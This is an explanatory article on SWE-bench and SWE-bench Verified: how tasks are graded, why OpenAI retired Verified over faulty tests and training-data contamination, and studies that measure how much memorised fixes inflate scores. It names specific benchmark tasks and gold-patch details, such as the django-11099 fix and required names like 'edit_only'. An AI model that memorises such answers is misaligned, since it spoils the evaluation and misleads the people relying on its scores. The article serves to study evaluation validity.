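# Contamination-resistant successors to SWE-bench, and what the gap in scores means

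## What does SWE-bench measure, and how is an answer graded?

SWE-bench measures whether an AI system can make requested changes to real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For each task, the system receives the written request and the project's code from before the request was resolved, and must change the code to resolve it. Automated tests that the system does not see then check whether the change works.

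From 2024 on, AI companies competed mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published after software developers had checked them. Both this subset and the original consist of public code with public solutions, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Several groups have since built *contamination-resistant* successors, which are designed to make this less likely, though not impossible. One is SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025. The best models at first solved around 23% of its public tasks, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, compared with more than 70% on Verified.

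Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench to be closer to an engineer's job than the coding tests of the time. HumanEval, the best known of those tests, has 164 handwritten exercises, mostly self-contained and solvable in a few lines. Much of the difficulty in SWE-bench is finding the code to change, since the average task has a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the developers' own fix changed about 33 of those lines.

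### One task from start to finish

On GitHub, an *issue* is a bug report or feature request. A *pull request* is a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests and kept the 11,407 merged ones that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded every candidate where the installation broke or no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The remaining 2,294 tasks make up the benchmark.

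One of these comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The issue concerns data files in the QDP format, where a line such as `read serr 1 2` is a command. A user complained that Astropy crashes on such a line unless it is in capitals. The user pointed out that the QDP program ignores case and that many people type these files by hand. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, received the text of the issue and the contents of the file that needed editing.

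Claude 2 located the line of code that recognises commands and changed its capitals to lower case. With that edit Astropy would accept `read serr` and refuse `READ SERR`, which is the same bug turned round. The developers had instead made the matching step ignore case, and had added a second change further down so that `NO`, the marker for a missing value, also works in either case. Their version is the *gold patch*, the reference answer. (A *patch* is a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.)

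SWE-bench attaches nine tests to this task. One is a *fail-to-pass* test, which fails on the old code and passes once the gold patch is applied, so it shows whether the bug is gone. The other eight are *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the gold patch and check whether a patch breaks code that already worked. Claude 2's patch failed the first test and broke existing ones too, so SWE-bench grades the task as not resolved.

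A system can solve a task without reproducing the gold patch. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude 2 wrote its own small conversion function, while the developers had only passed an extra argument to an existing function. Jimenez and colleagues thought Claude 2's solution was inelegant, but it passed all ten tests, so the task counted as solved.

A script grades each answer. It restores the old code, installs the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the system's patch and runs the test files. If the patch will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair it, the task scores zero. Otherwise, every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test listed for the task must pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails one test of existing behaviour scores zero. The median task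 has 51 such tests.

### Correct patches that fail, incomplete patches that pass

A patch can pass the tests without fully resolving the issue. In an invented example, a user reports that a library's `average` function crashes on an empty list and on a list that contains only blanks. The developers decide that it should return 0 in both cases, but they test only that `average([])` equals 0.

System A makes the function return "not a number", the usual value for an undefined result, in both cases. This fixes both crashes and is consistent with the issue, but A fails, which is a *false rejection*. System B makes the function return 0 for the empty list and doesn't fix the other crash, but it passes, which is a *false acceptance*.

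*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn in which a user noticed that a setting named `copy` had no effect and asked whether there was an explanation. The developers decided to retire the setting after a discussion that the system under test cannot access. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning in the developers' exact words. A system that made `copy` work would fail, even though that is a sensible response to the issue.

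SWE-bench can also accept an incorrect patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, which was rejecting an ordinary point because it treated the coordinates as imaginary. A patch from the coding system CodeStory passes the tests, but SymPy raises the error correctly only with the gold patch. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the developers changed in their original fix, so a patch can break other parts of the project without affecting its grade.

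False rejections push a score down and false acceptances push it up. The score alone gives no clue as to which effect is larger.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, and suspected that impossible tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, chosen at random. Three developers reviewed each task independently. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and the extent to which the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take. The developers were not necessarily experts in the project they were reviewing, though each had to pass a trial on tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled.

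OpenAI then took the harshest of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3 on either question, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Altogether, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. To get to 500, it kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and picked the rest at random. It acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

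The best score for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on Verified, partly because Verified has a smaller share of long tasks. About 22% of tasks in the full set would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% in Verified. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the filter had also removed impossible tasks.

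Reviewers had a rating for tests that were too strict, but they could report tests too weak to catch a wrong patch only in a free-text field. Verified therefore offers much more protection against rejecting correct patches than against accepting wrong ones.

### What the 500 tasks are like

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of software work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from five of the 12 projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

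Most of the fixes are small. The reviewers expected 39% to take an engineer who knows the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. These estimates may be low. Brand and Denain cite a check by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. However, four tasks are too few to be conclusive, and it is unclear how well those engineers knew the projects.

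The size of the fixes is consistent with the reviewers' estimates. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks require changes to only one or two lines, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives an average of 14.3 changed lines in 1.25 files. But short fixes are not always easy. Claude 2 missed the two-line Astropy fix even with the right file in its input.

Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can independently fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects. They are much more reluctant to generalise further, because most engineers work on private code that no model has seen, often with vaguer instructions and tasks that include designing new features.

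### What goes into a score

The main score is the *resolve rate*, also called pass@1, which is the share of tasks that a system solves on a single attempt. The system may test and discard any number of drafts while it works, but it submits one patch per task.

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a codebase, it needs a *scaffold*, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A resolve rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. To compare models more fairly, SWE-bench now runs them all with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that provides only a command line.

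A system can also pass without working out a solution, in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Contamination* means that the model met the task or its solution in training and may reproduce it from memory. *Retrieval at test time* means that the system finds a published answer during the test, for instance on the web. It can also find one in the project's own files, because a project stored with git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, carries its history, and a careless copy includes the later commit in which the developers fixed the bug. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the group, in its own runs, cuts the network connection and deletes all history after the date of the issue. Those steps address retrieval but can't remove what a model learned in training, and OpenAI warned on the day it published Verified that models trained on internet text had probably seen the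 tasks.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

When Jimenez and colleagues first tested models in 2023, the best of them, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the full set. A keyword search chose which files to show the model, which then wrote one patch without running any code. This setup was far simpler than a modern scaffold. At one of the settings they tried, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks.

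Letting models explore the code themselves raised scores considerably. SWE-agent, an early scaffold of this kind, reached 12.47% on the full set in March 2024, according to the news log on the SWE-bench website. By August the top score on the full set was 20%, and GPT-4o's 33.2% was the first top score on Verified. In July 2025 mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on Verified with a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, which suggests that much of the progress now came from the models. By early 2026 the top score was about 81%, with TechInformed reporting 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

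These numbers do not form a single trend, because the task set changed in 2024 and the scaffolds changed throughout. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent tester, is better for comparison because nearly every model ran on the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% there, several points below the reported figure, and the strongest models of early 2026 scored around 78%. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.0%. Scores rose most on the longer tasks. Of the 42 tasks that reviewers had estimated would take one to four hours, Opus 4.5 solved 40% and Opus 5 solved 90%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because it has reached *saturation*, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to separate them.

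A score of 97% is also suspiciously high. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in Verified were invalid because their issues were too unclear or their tests too restrictive to grade answers fairly. Either that estimate was too high, or the best models are passing some of the invalid tasks by guessing luckily or by knowing the answer. OpenAI had already retired Verified in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) connects this reversal with contamination and errors in the reference answers.

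## Why did OpenAI stop using SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and the leading models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI announced on February 23, 2026 that it no longer reported Verified scores, and it advised other developers to stop too.

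Progress on the benchmark had slowed by then. The top score rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% about a year later, but only to 80.9% in the six months after that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points lower than Opus 4.5, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI. The plateau could mean that models had reached the limit of their ability, or that nobody could pass most of the remaining tasks without inside knowledge.

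OpenAI researchers were reading GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the text a model writes for itself as it works) when they saw the model use a name that the hidden test required but the task never mentioned. This gave OpenAI reason to suspect the tasks, and Glaese says it set off the whole investigation.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its 2025 model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, compared with three in 2024. Whenever one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. Watkins believes that the engineers could also see the models' attempted solutions. She points out that it is much easier to notice an unfair test by comparing it with a capable system's best attempt than by reading the test on its own.

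The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI calls a test *narrow* if it insists on a detail of the developers' solution that the task doesn't specify, and *wide* if it checks for functions that the task doesn't request. Both lead to false rejections. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Result of the review | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
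|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |

pylint-4551, one of the tasks with a narrow test, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of how software is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable should hold. For a variable `a` declared as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

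The developers wrote a new helper function for this, `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden test file imports it. If a system puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or adds it to an existing function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The system then scores zero on the task, even if its diagrams are exactly what the user asked for.

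This task got past the filter that Jimenez and colleagues had set up against such cases, and then past the three reviewers in 2024.

The wide test in sympy-18199 concerns the SymPy function `nthroot_mod`. Given the numbers a, n and p, the function looks for every x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, that remainder is 0, so x = 0 is always a solution, but according to the issue, the function misses it. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 in its answer but doesn't.

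That is a small repair, but the developers' pull request resolved three issues at once. One change made the function work for composite values of p, such as 15, and not only for primes. SWE-bench gives the model the text of only one issue but runs the tests for all three. OpenAI reports that models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the other tests.

### How many of the 500 tasks are flawed?

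The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. Tasks with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, but there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI left out, particularly tasks whose tests are too weak. If a wrong patch can pass, o3 would tend to "solve" the task every time, so the task would never have come up for review.

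Even 16.4% is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. They started with 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 to be invalid. They used a strict standard because they wanted an upper bound. For instance, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. A harsher standard alone is therefore unlikely to explain OpenAI's higher count. OpenAI had more reviewers for each task, and they probably had model solutions to compare, so they may have found faults that Brand and Denain missed.

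If the 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. That would explain the slowdown well. SWE-bench's creators put the ceiling higher, between 87% and 95%, according to Latent Space.

Later scores exceeded both estimates. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which means it failed about 15 of the 500 tasks. Unless someone had repaired the tests in the meantime, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. Prior exposure to the answers may explain some of those passes.

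### What the models remembered

OpenAI tested for such knowledge by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in Verified, GPT-5 received the ID number, description, gold patch and hidden tests, and used them to try to elicit each model's knowledge of the task.

GPT-5 had 15 turns per task. After each answer, it could rewrite the question or the standing instructions, or supply the opening words of the tested model's next reply. After every turn, a separate model judged how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, another judge checked the cases rated "strong" for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

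All three models produced parts of gold patches or task descriptions for some tasks. The clearest published example is from Gemini 3 Flash, which received only the task ID django-11099 and a request for the full text and patch. The task concerns a Django rule that lets a username end with a line break. Gemini described the problem and gave the correct fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places. It also gave the right file and line numbers, which would be very hard to work out from an ID.

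The example from GPT-5.2 is less clear-cut. In django-11451, Django queries its database for a user even when nobody has supplied a username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue's title, and GPT-5.2 produced the line that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI says this is the exact gold patch, but the developers put the line after Django looks for the username under other names, such as an email field, and GPT-5.2 put it before. With GPT-5.2's version, Django would reject anyone whose username arrives under another name. GPT-5.2 had itself labelled the patch as approximate.

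Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word, and correctly named the file and function they came from. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and a system taking the test can open the file and read them. The example shows that Opus 4.5 had learned Astropy's source code in great detail. It's much weaker evidence that it had learned the solution, especially since GPT-5 had already stated in its question what the change was meant to stop.

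OpenAI's conclusion that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions is still reasonable. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found far fewer signs of contamination, and no model produced a complete gold patch there. If the signs of contamination came only from GPT-5 giving the models the answers, the results on the two benchmarks should have been more similar.

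But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so the contamination could affect a handful of tasks or hundreds. It is also hard to tell how much recall raises a model's score, because nobody spends 15 turns prompting the model for the fix during the test, and it may remember a fix that it could have written anyway. Other researchers have since run experiments to try to measure the effect on scores.

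### How memory helps a model pass an unfair test

Memorization helps a model most when the tests are unfair. In django-14725, the task is to let a web form edit existing records without creating new ones. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. A developer who named it `allow_new` could implement everything described in the issue and still fail the tests.

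GPT-5.2 used the right parameter name, `edit_only`. Its chain of thought mentioned an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django. The code it was given was an unfinished version of 4.1, from before the parameter existed. The name apparently came from the release notes for the finished version, so GPT-5.2 could have produced it without having seen SWE-bench.

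This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible. Suppose that two models are equally good programmers and, using only the information in the tasks, both solve the 418 of 500 in which OpenAI found no serious fault. Each scores 83.6%. If one of them also happens to know the names required in 31 of the flawed tasks, its score rises to 89.8%. That difference of 6.2 points doesn't come from better engineering, yet it is larger than all the progress in the six months before the audit.

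The real effect for GPT-5.2 was probably smaller, since it may have guessed some of the names. In the Pylint task, for example, an existing helper function is called `get_visibility`, so `get_annotation` is a fairly natural choice, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might guess it. Guessing well is some evidence that a model can follow the project's style, but Glaese says that guessing a function's name isn't what OpenAI wanted to measure.

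OpenAI also claimed that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The audit supports a more limited claim. Near 80%, a gain of a few points could come from memory, lucky guesses or better programming, and the score doesn't show which, so there is good reason to ignore small differences between the leading models. The audit does not show that memory caused most of the recent gains, and it has little bearing on the much larger rise from 33.2%.

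### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. It had already been doing so for several months. Watkins's first reason is that Pro is harder. Its tasks are bigger than those in Verified, and models still had plenty of room to improve on it. She also liked that Pro covers more projects and several programming languages.

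Contamination was the other consideration. Benchmark publishers often add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers recognise the files and leave them out of training. Glaese explains that this doesn't work well for SWE-bench, because the tasks come from public projects whose GitHub pages don't carry the string. A developer can filter out every copy of the benchmark and still train on the original bug reports and fixes. Pro's public set has the same weakness in principle, but OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in its questioning.

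OpenAI did not expect Pro to last forever, and said it was building private tests. It cited GDPval as a model. In that benchmark, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach is expensive, but it keeps the answers off the internet and doesn't depend on automated tests that may be too narrow. According to The Decoder, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of Pro within months, after an audit found that roughly 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

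### How others responded

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for abandoning Verified. A contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, particularly the makers of openly available models, so OpenAI would benefit if people stopped using it. Latent Space noted, however, that OpenAI was endorsing a test on which it was well behind, and that even Google's Gemini 3 scored higher than OpenAI's models. Other people can check the faulty tests and the published transcripts without trusting OpenAI's motives.

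Some organisations moved away from Verified for their own reasons. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped it long before the audit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says CAIS switched because models were nearing the ceiling of earlier tests, and that developers were also switching.

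Others kept using Verified. Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for its model Claude Mythos Preview after the audit. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", a harsher verdict than in 2025, when Brand and Denain called the error rate relatively low in a review for the group. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* still lists it among the 59 tests used to calculate the group's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability. Keeping it there is defensible, because a test with some bad tasks can still separate a weak model from a strong one, even if it is little help in telling which of two leading models is better.

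Ofir Press (2026), one of the creators of SWE-bench, rejects the idea that public data makes such a benchmark invalid. He argues that models score close to 0% when these tests first appear, which they wouldn't do if they had memorised the answers. Claude 2's score of 1.96% in 2023 fits his argument, since the fixes were already public by then, and it shows that having the answers somewhere in the training data does not by itself produce a high score. But Claude 2 was a much weaker model than those of 2026, and its setup was far simpler. SWE-bench also became far more popular after 2023, so its tasks had many more chances to end up in later models' training data. Gemini's answer when given only an ID number suggests that some later models were trained on them.

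## How much does memory of the benchmark raise scores?

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that familiarity with SWE-bench Verified raised most models' scores by 4 to 11 percentage points. Neither included the strongest models of 2026, and part of the increase probably has other causes.

Familiarity can mean that a model remembers the fix for a particular task, as Gemini 3 Flash did when OpenAI gave it only a task ID. It can also mean that the model knows the project well, for example where Django keeps its database code and what the functions there are called. Knowing the project isn't cheating, since a developer who has worked on Django for years knows these things too, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well the model would handle a company's private code.

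### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched one of the files that the gold patch changes.

| Source of the issues | Number of issues | Correct answers, by model |
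|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | up to 53% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76%. Some issues, including about a quarter of those in Verified, reveal the answer by mentioning a file. The pattern remained when Liang and colleagues excluded these issues.

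"The SWE-Bench Illusion" concludes that models have memorised individual tasks in Verified and are also biased towards the 12 projects in SWE-bench. There are other possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI removed tasks with vague issues when it made Verified, so the file that needs fixing should be easier to guess there than in the rest of SWE-bench. The seven other projects, which include NumPy and PyTorch, may also have less predictable layouts. On the other hand, most of the newer issues were written after SWE-bench was made, but not necessarily after the models were trained. If the models had seen some of those fixes too, the comparison understates the effect of memory.

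A second test gives better evidence that models remember individual tasks, because a clear issue might help a model find the right file but is much less help in reproducing the developers' exact code. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again using the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the models' code also appeared in the developers' version (a token is a word or part of a word). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

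In another test, eight models were given the lines just before each fix and asked to continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one part of the fix word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The test covered only Verified, so without another benchmark for comparison, we can't tell how many of the matches were just easy lines to predict.

None of these tests measures the resolve rate. A system taking SWE-bench can search the code for the right file, so memorizing the file's location may only save some time.

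### Solutions that never vary

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) looked for memory by comparing a model's repeated solutions to the same issue, which should vary a little in their details unless the model has memorised them. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 the issues from nine tasks in Verified, five times each, in separate conversations and without the code.

In two tasks, django-11099 and django-11451, the model produced the same patch all five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. OpenAI had already used both tasks as examples of contamination. All ten patches applied and passed the tests, although the model had not seen the code. In a third task, the patches were almost identical to one another, but they differed from the gold patch and could not be applied. Song suggests that the model had memorised somebody else's solution.

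On the Astropy task from OpenAI's audit, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the problem each time and wrote five different patches, none of which passed. This is another reason to doubt that Opus 4.5 had memorised the fix when OpenAI questioned it.

A model may match a very short fix without having memorised it, because there are few sensible ways to write one. It's much harder to explain without memorisation how a model could put the right change in the right place in a file it can't see. But Song tested only one model and chose six of the nine tasks because of suspected contamination or faulty tests, so the experiment can't show how common memorised solutions are.

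### Disguising the code

One way to measure the effect on the resolve rate is to disguise a task so that the model no longer recognises it, and see if the score falls. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a tool for this called SchrodingerRepo. It makes four changes:

1. It rewords the issue. One language model writes the new version and another checks that no requirement is missing, and then an engineer reviews it.
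2. It renames the project's own files, classes and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Ledger` would then replace `Query` in other names as well. Names that belong to Python or to outside libraries stay the same.
3. It changes the order of functions and classes within a file, as long as the program still runs.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way, and still has the bug.

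The renaming leaves the project's files unchanged. A translator between the model and the project shows the model all code and test results with the new names. It converts the model's commands back to the real names before running them.

Reordering and rewriting alter the files, so Chen and colleagues ran the task's tests on every altered version. They kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. The bug was therefore still there, and the code otherwise worked as before in everything the tests checked. Reviewers also checked 100 examples of each type of change. The final patches were graded with the usual SWE-bench tests.

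Each model used mini-SWE-agent and attempted three differently disguised versions of every task. The table shows the average resolve rates:

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
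| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.1's score, for example, fell by 8.4 points, a relative drop of about 19% from its original score.

The three models that attempted all 500 tasks lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. Gemini lost 14.4 points, but its drop is not comparable with the others. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, to save money.

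Renaming had the largest effect. It alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes together, and it accounted for most of GPT-5.1's loss. Rewording the issue made little or no difference, which suggests that the models did not rely on recognising its exact wording. Reordering and rewriting also had small effects, but Chen and colleagues applied them only to files or code that the gold patch touches. The rest of the project kept its familiar order and style, so changing all of it might have lowered scores further.

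One Django task shows why the names matter. When a database field has a fixed list of choices, Django gives it a method called `get_FOO_display`, where `FOO` stands for the field's name. The reported bug is that Django overwrites this method even if the user has written their own version. In the original code, the model searched the database folder for that name and found the right place immediately. In the disguised version, the folder was called `storage_engine` and the method's name began with `render`, so the model had to read much more of the project to find the same code. It submitted the same patch, but needed 217 actions instead of 37. Across all tasks, more than 80% of the extra actions by DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini went into exploring the project, and the rest into editing and testing.

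Before the main experiment, Chen and colleagues also estimated how many tasks the models recognised. They gave the models each issue piece by piece, without any code, and human judges checked the answers for details that had not yet been revealed. Every model's answers showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from general knowledge of the project.

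### Is the disguised code simply harder to understand?

Scores might also fall because the new names are confusing. Programmers rely on names to understand code, and `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for something that handles database queries. A developer who had never used Django would probably find the disguised version harder too. If so, scores would drop even for a model with no memory of the benchmark.

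To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that collects recent issues. The tasks were all newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have seen the fixes in training. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) in each version, original and disguised. The researchers conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve.

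This is useful evidence, but it can't support such a firm conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini's relative drop on Verified was 24%, which on the new tasks would mean solving four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. A drop of 11.2 percentage points would have been easier to detect, because it would have left only about seven solved tasks. Confusing names would also do little harm if the model mostly solved tasks where the issue points straight to the faulty code.

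The number of actions also gives some support to the memory explanation. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. If unfamiliar names alone made a project much harder to explore, the increase on the new tasks should have been larger. However, the new tasks may come from smaller projects, where there's less to search. Chen and colleagues found that the extra effort was greater in popular, long-established projects. Models were probably trained on more code from those projects, but they are probably also larger.

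In another experiment, they disguised three different projects and asked models 144 questions about how the code works. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, mostly because of the renaming, while DeepSeek's barely changed. The questions don't ask for a bug fix, so a memorised patch is unlikely to explain the fall. Either GPT-5.4-mini was already familiar with the projects, or the new names made the code harder for it to understand.

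It is also unclear how much the results apply to leading models. DeepSeek had the highest original score of the four models and lost the fewest points, but it needed an average of 100 actions, up from 46, and processed about 3.5 times as much text. A stronger model that searches thoroughly might lose even fewer points.

GPT-5.1's original score of 44.6% is surprisingly low, given that the older GPT-5 reached 71.8% with another scaffold. GPT-5.1 took only about 20 actions per task, so it may have run with settings that discourage long searches. In that case, some of its loss would come from stopping early.

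The drop of 6.0 to 11.2 points is therefore best read as the combined effect of remembering fixes, knowing the projects and losing helpful names. A larger control, with a strong model and several hundred new tasks, would make it possible to say more.

Chen and colleagues cite other work that alters existing tasks. *Saving SWE-Bench* makes the tasks more realistic, and *RepoMirage* changes the structure of the projects. Once the altered tasks are published, developers can train on them, as with the originals. SchrodingerRepo can generate new names for every run, so there's no single disguised version to memorise.

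### Removing tasks that the models had probably seen

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data and left the rest unchanged. They assume that companies train on recent copies of public projects, so if a project was in the training data, any fix still in its code when data collection ended was probably there too.

BenchChecker first tests whether a model was trained on a project's code. It finds passages that recur in the code, shows the model the beginning of one, and checks whether the model can produce a rare word that comes next. According to this test, every closed model in the study had been trained on all 12 projects.

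BenchChecker then compares the gold patch with the project's code on the last date covered by the training data. Developers may have rewritten the fix by then, so if the comparison is inconclusive, BenchChecker copies the later code into the old, buggy version and runs the task's tests. If the tests pass, the task counts as contaminated.

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on open models whose training data is public. For one of these, StarCoder2, it correctly flagged 98% of the contaminated tasks in Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones. BenchChecker is therefore good at detecting whether a fix was in the training data, but it can't show whether the model remembers the fix.

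They then recalculated the scores of the ten best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. For most of them, 174 of the 500 tasks counted as clean. The table includes the systems with the smallest and largest drops:

| System | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks only | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |
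| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 8.3 | 11.8% |

Part of this drop comes from the clean set's longer tasks rather than from memory. Tasks rated one to four hours make up 14.4% of the clean set, compared with 8.4% of Verified. If the clean set had the same mix of difficulty as Verified, Claude Sonnet 4's drop would be about 5.3 points instead of 8.3, and Doubao-Seed's would be 1.2 instead of 4.1.

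The clean tasks may also be harder than other tasks with the same estimated length. The developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of them, perhaps because that part of the code was complicated.

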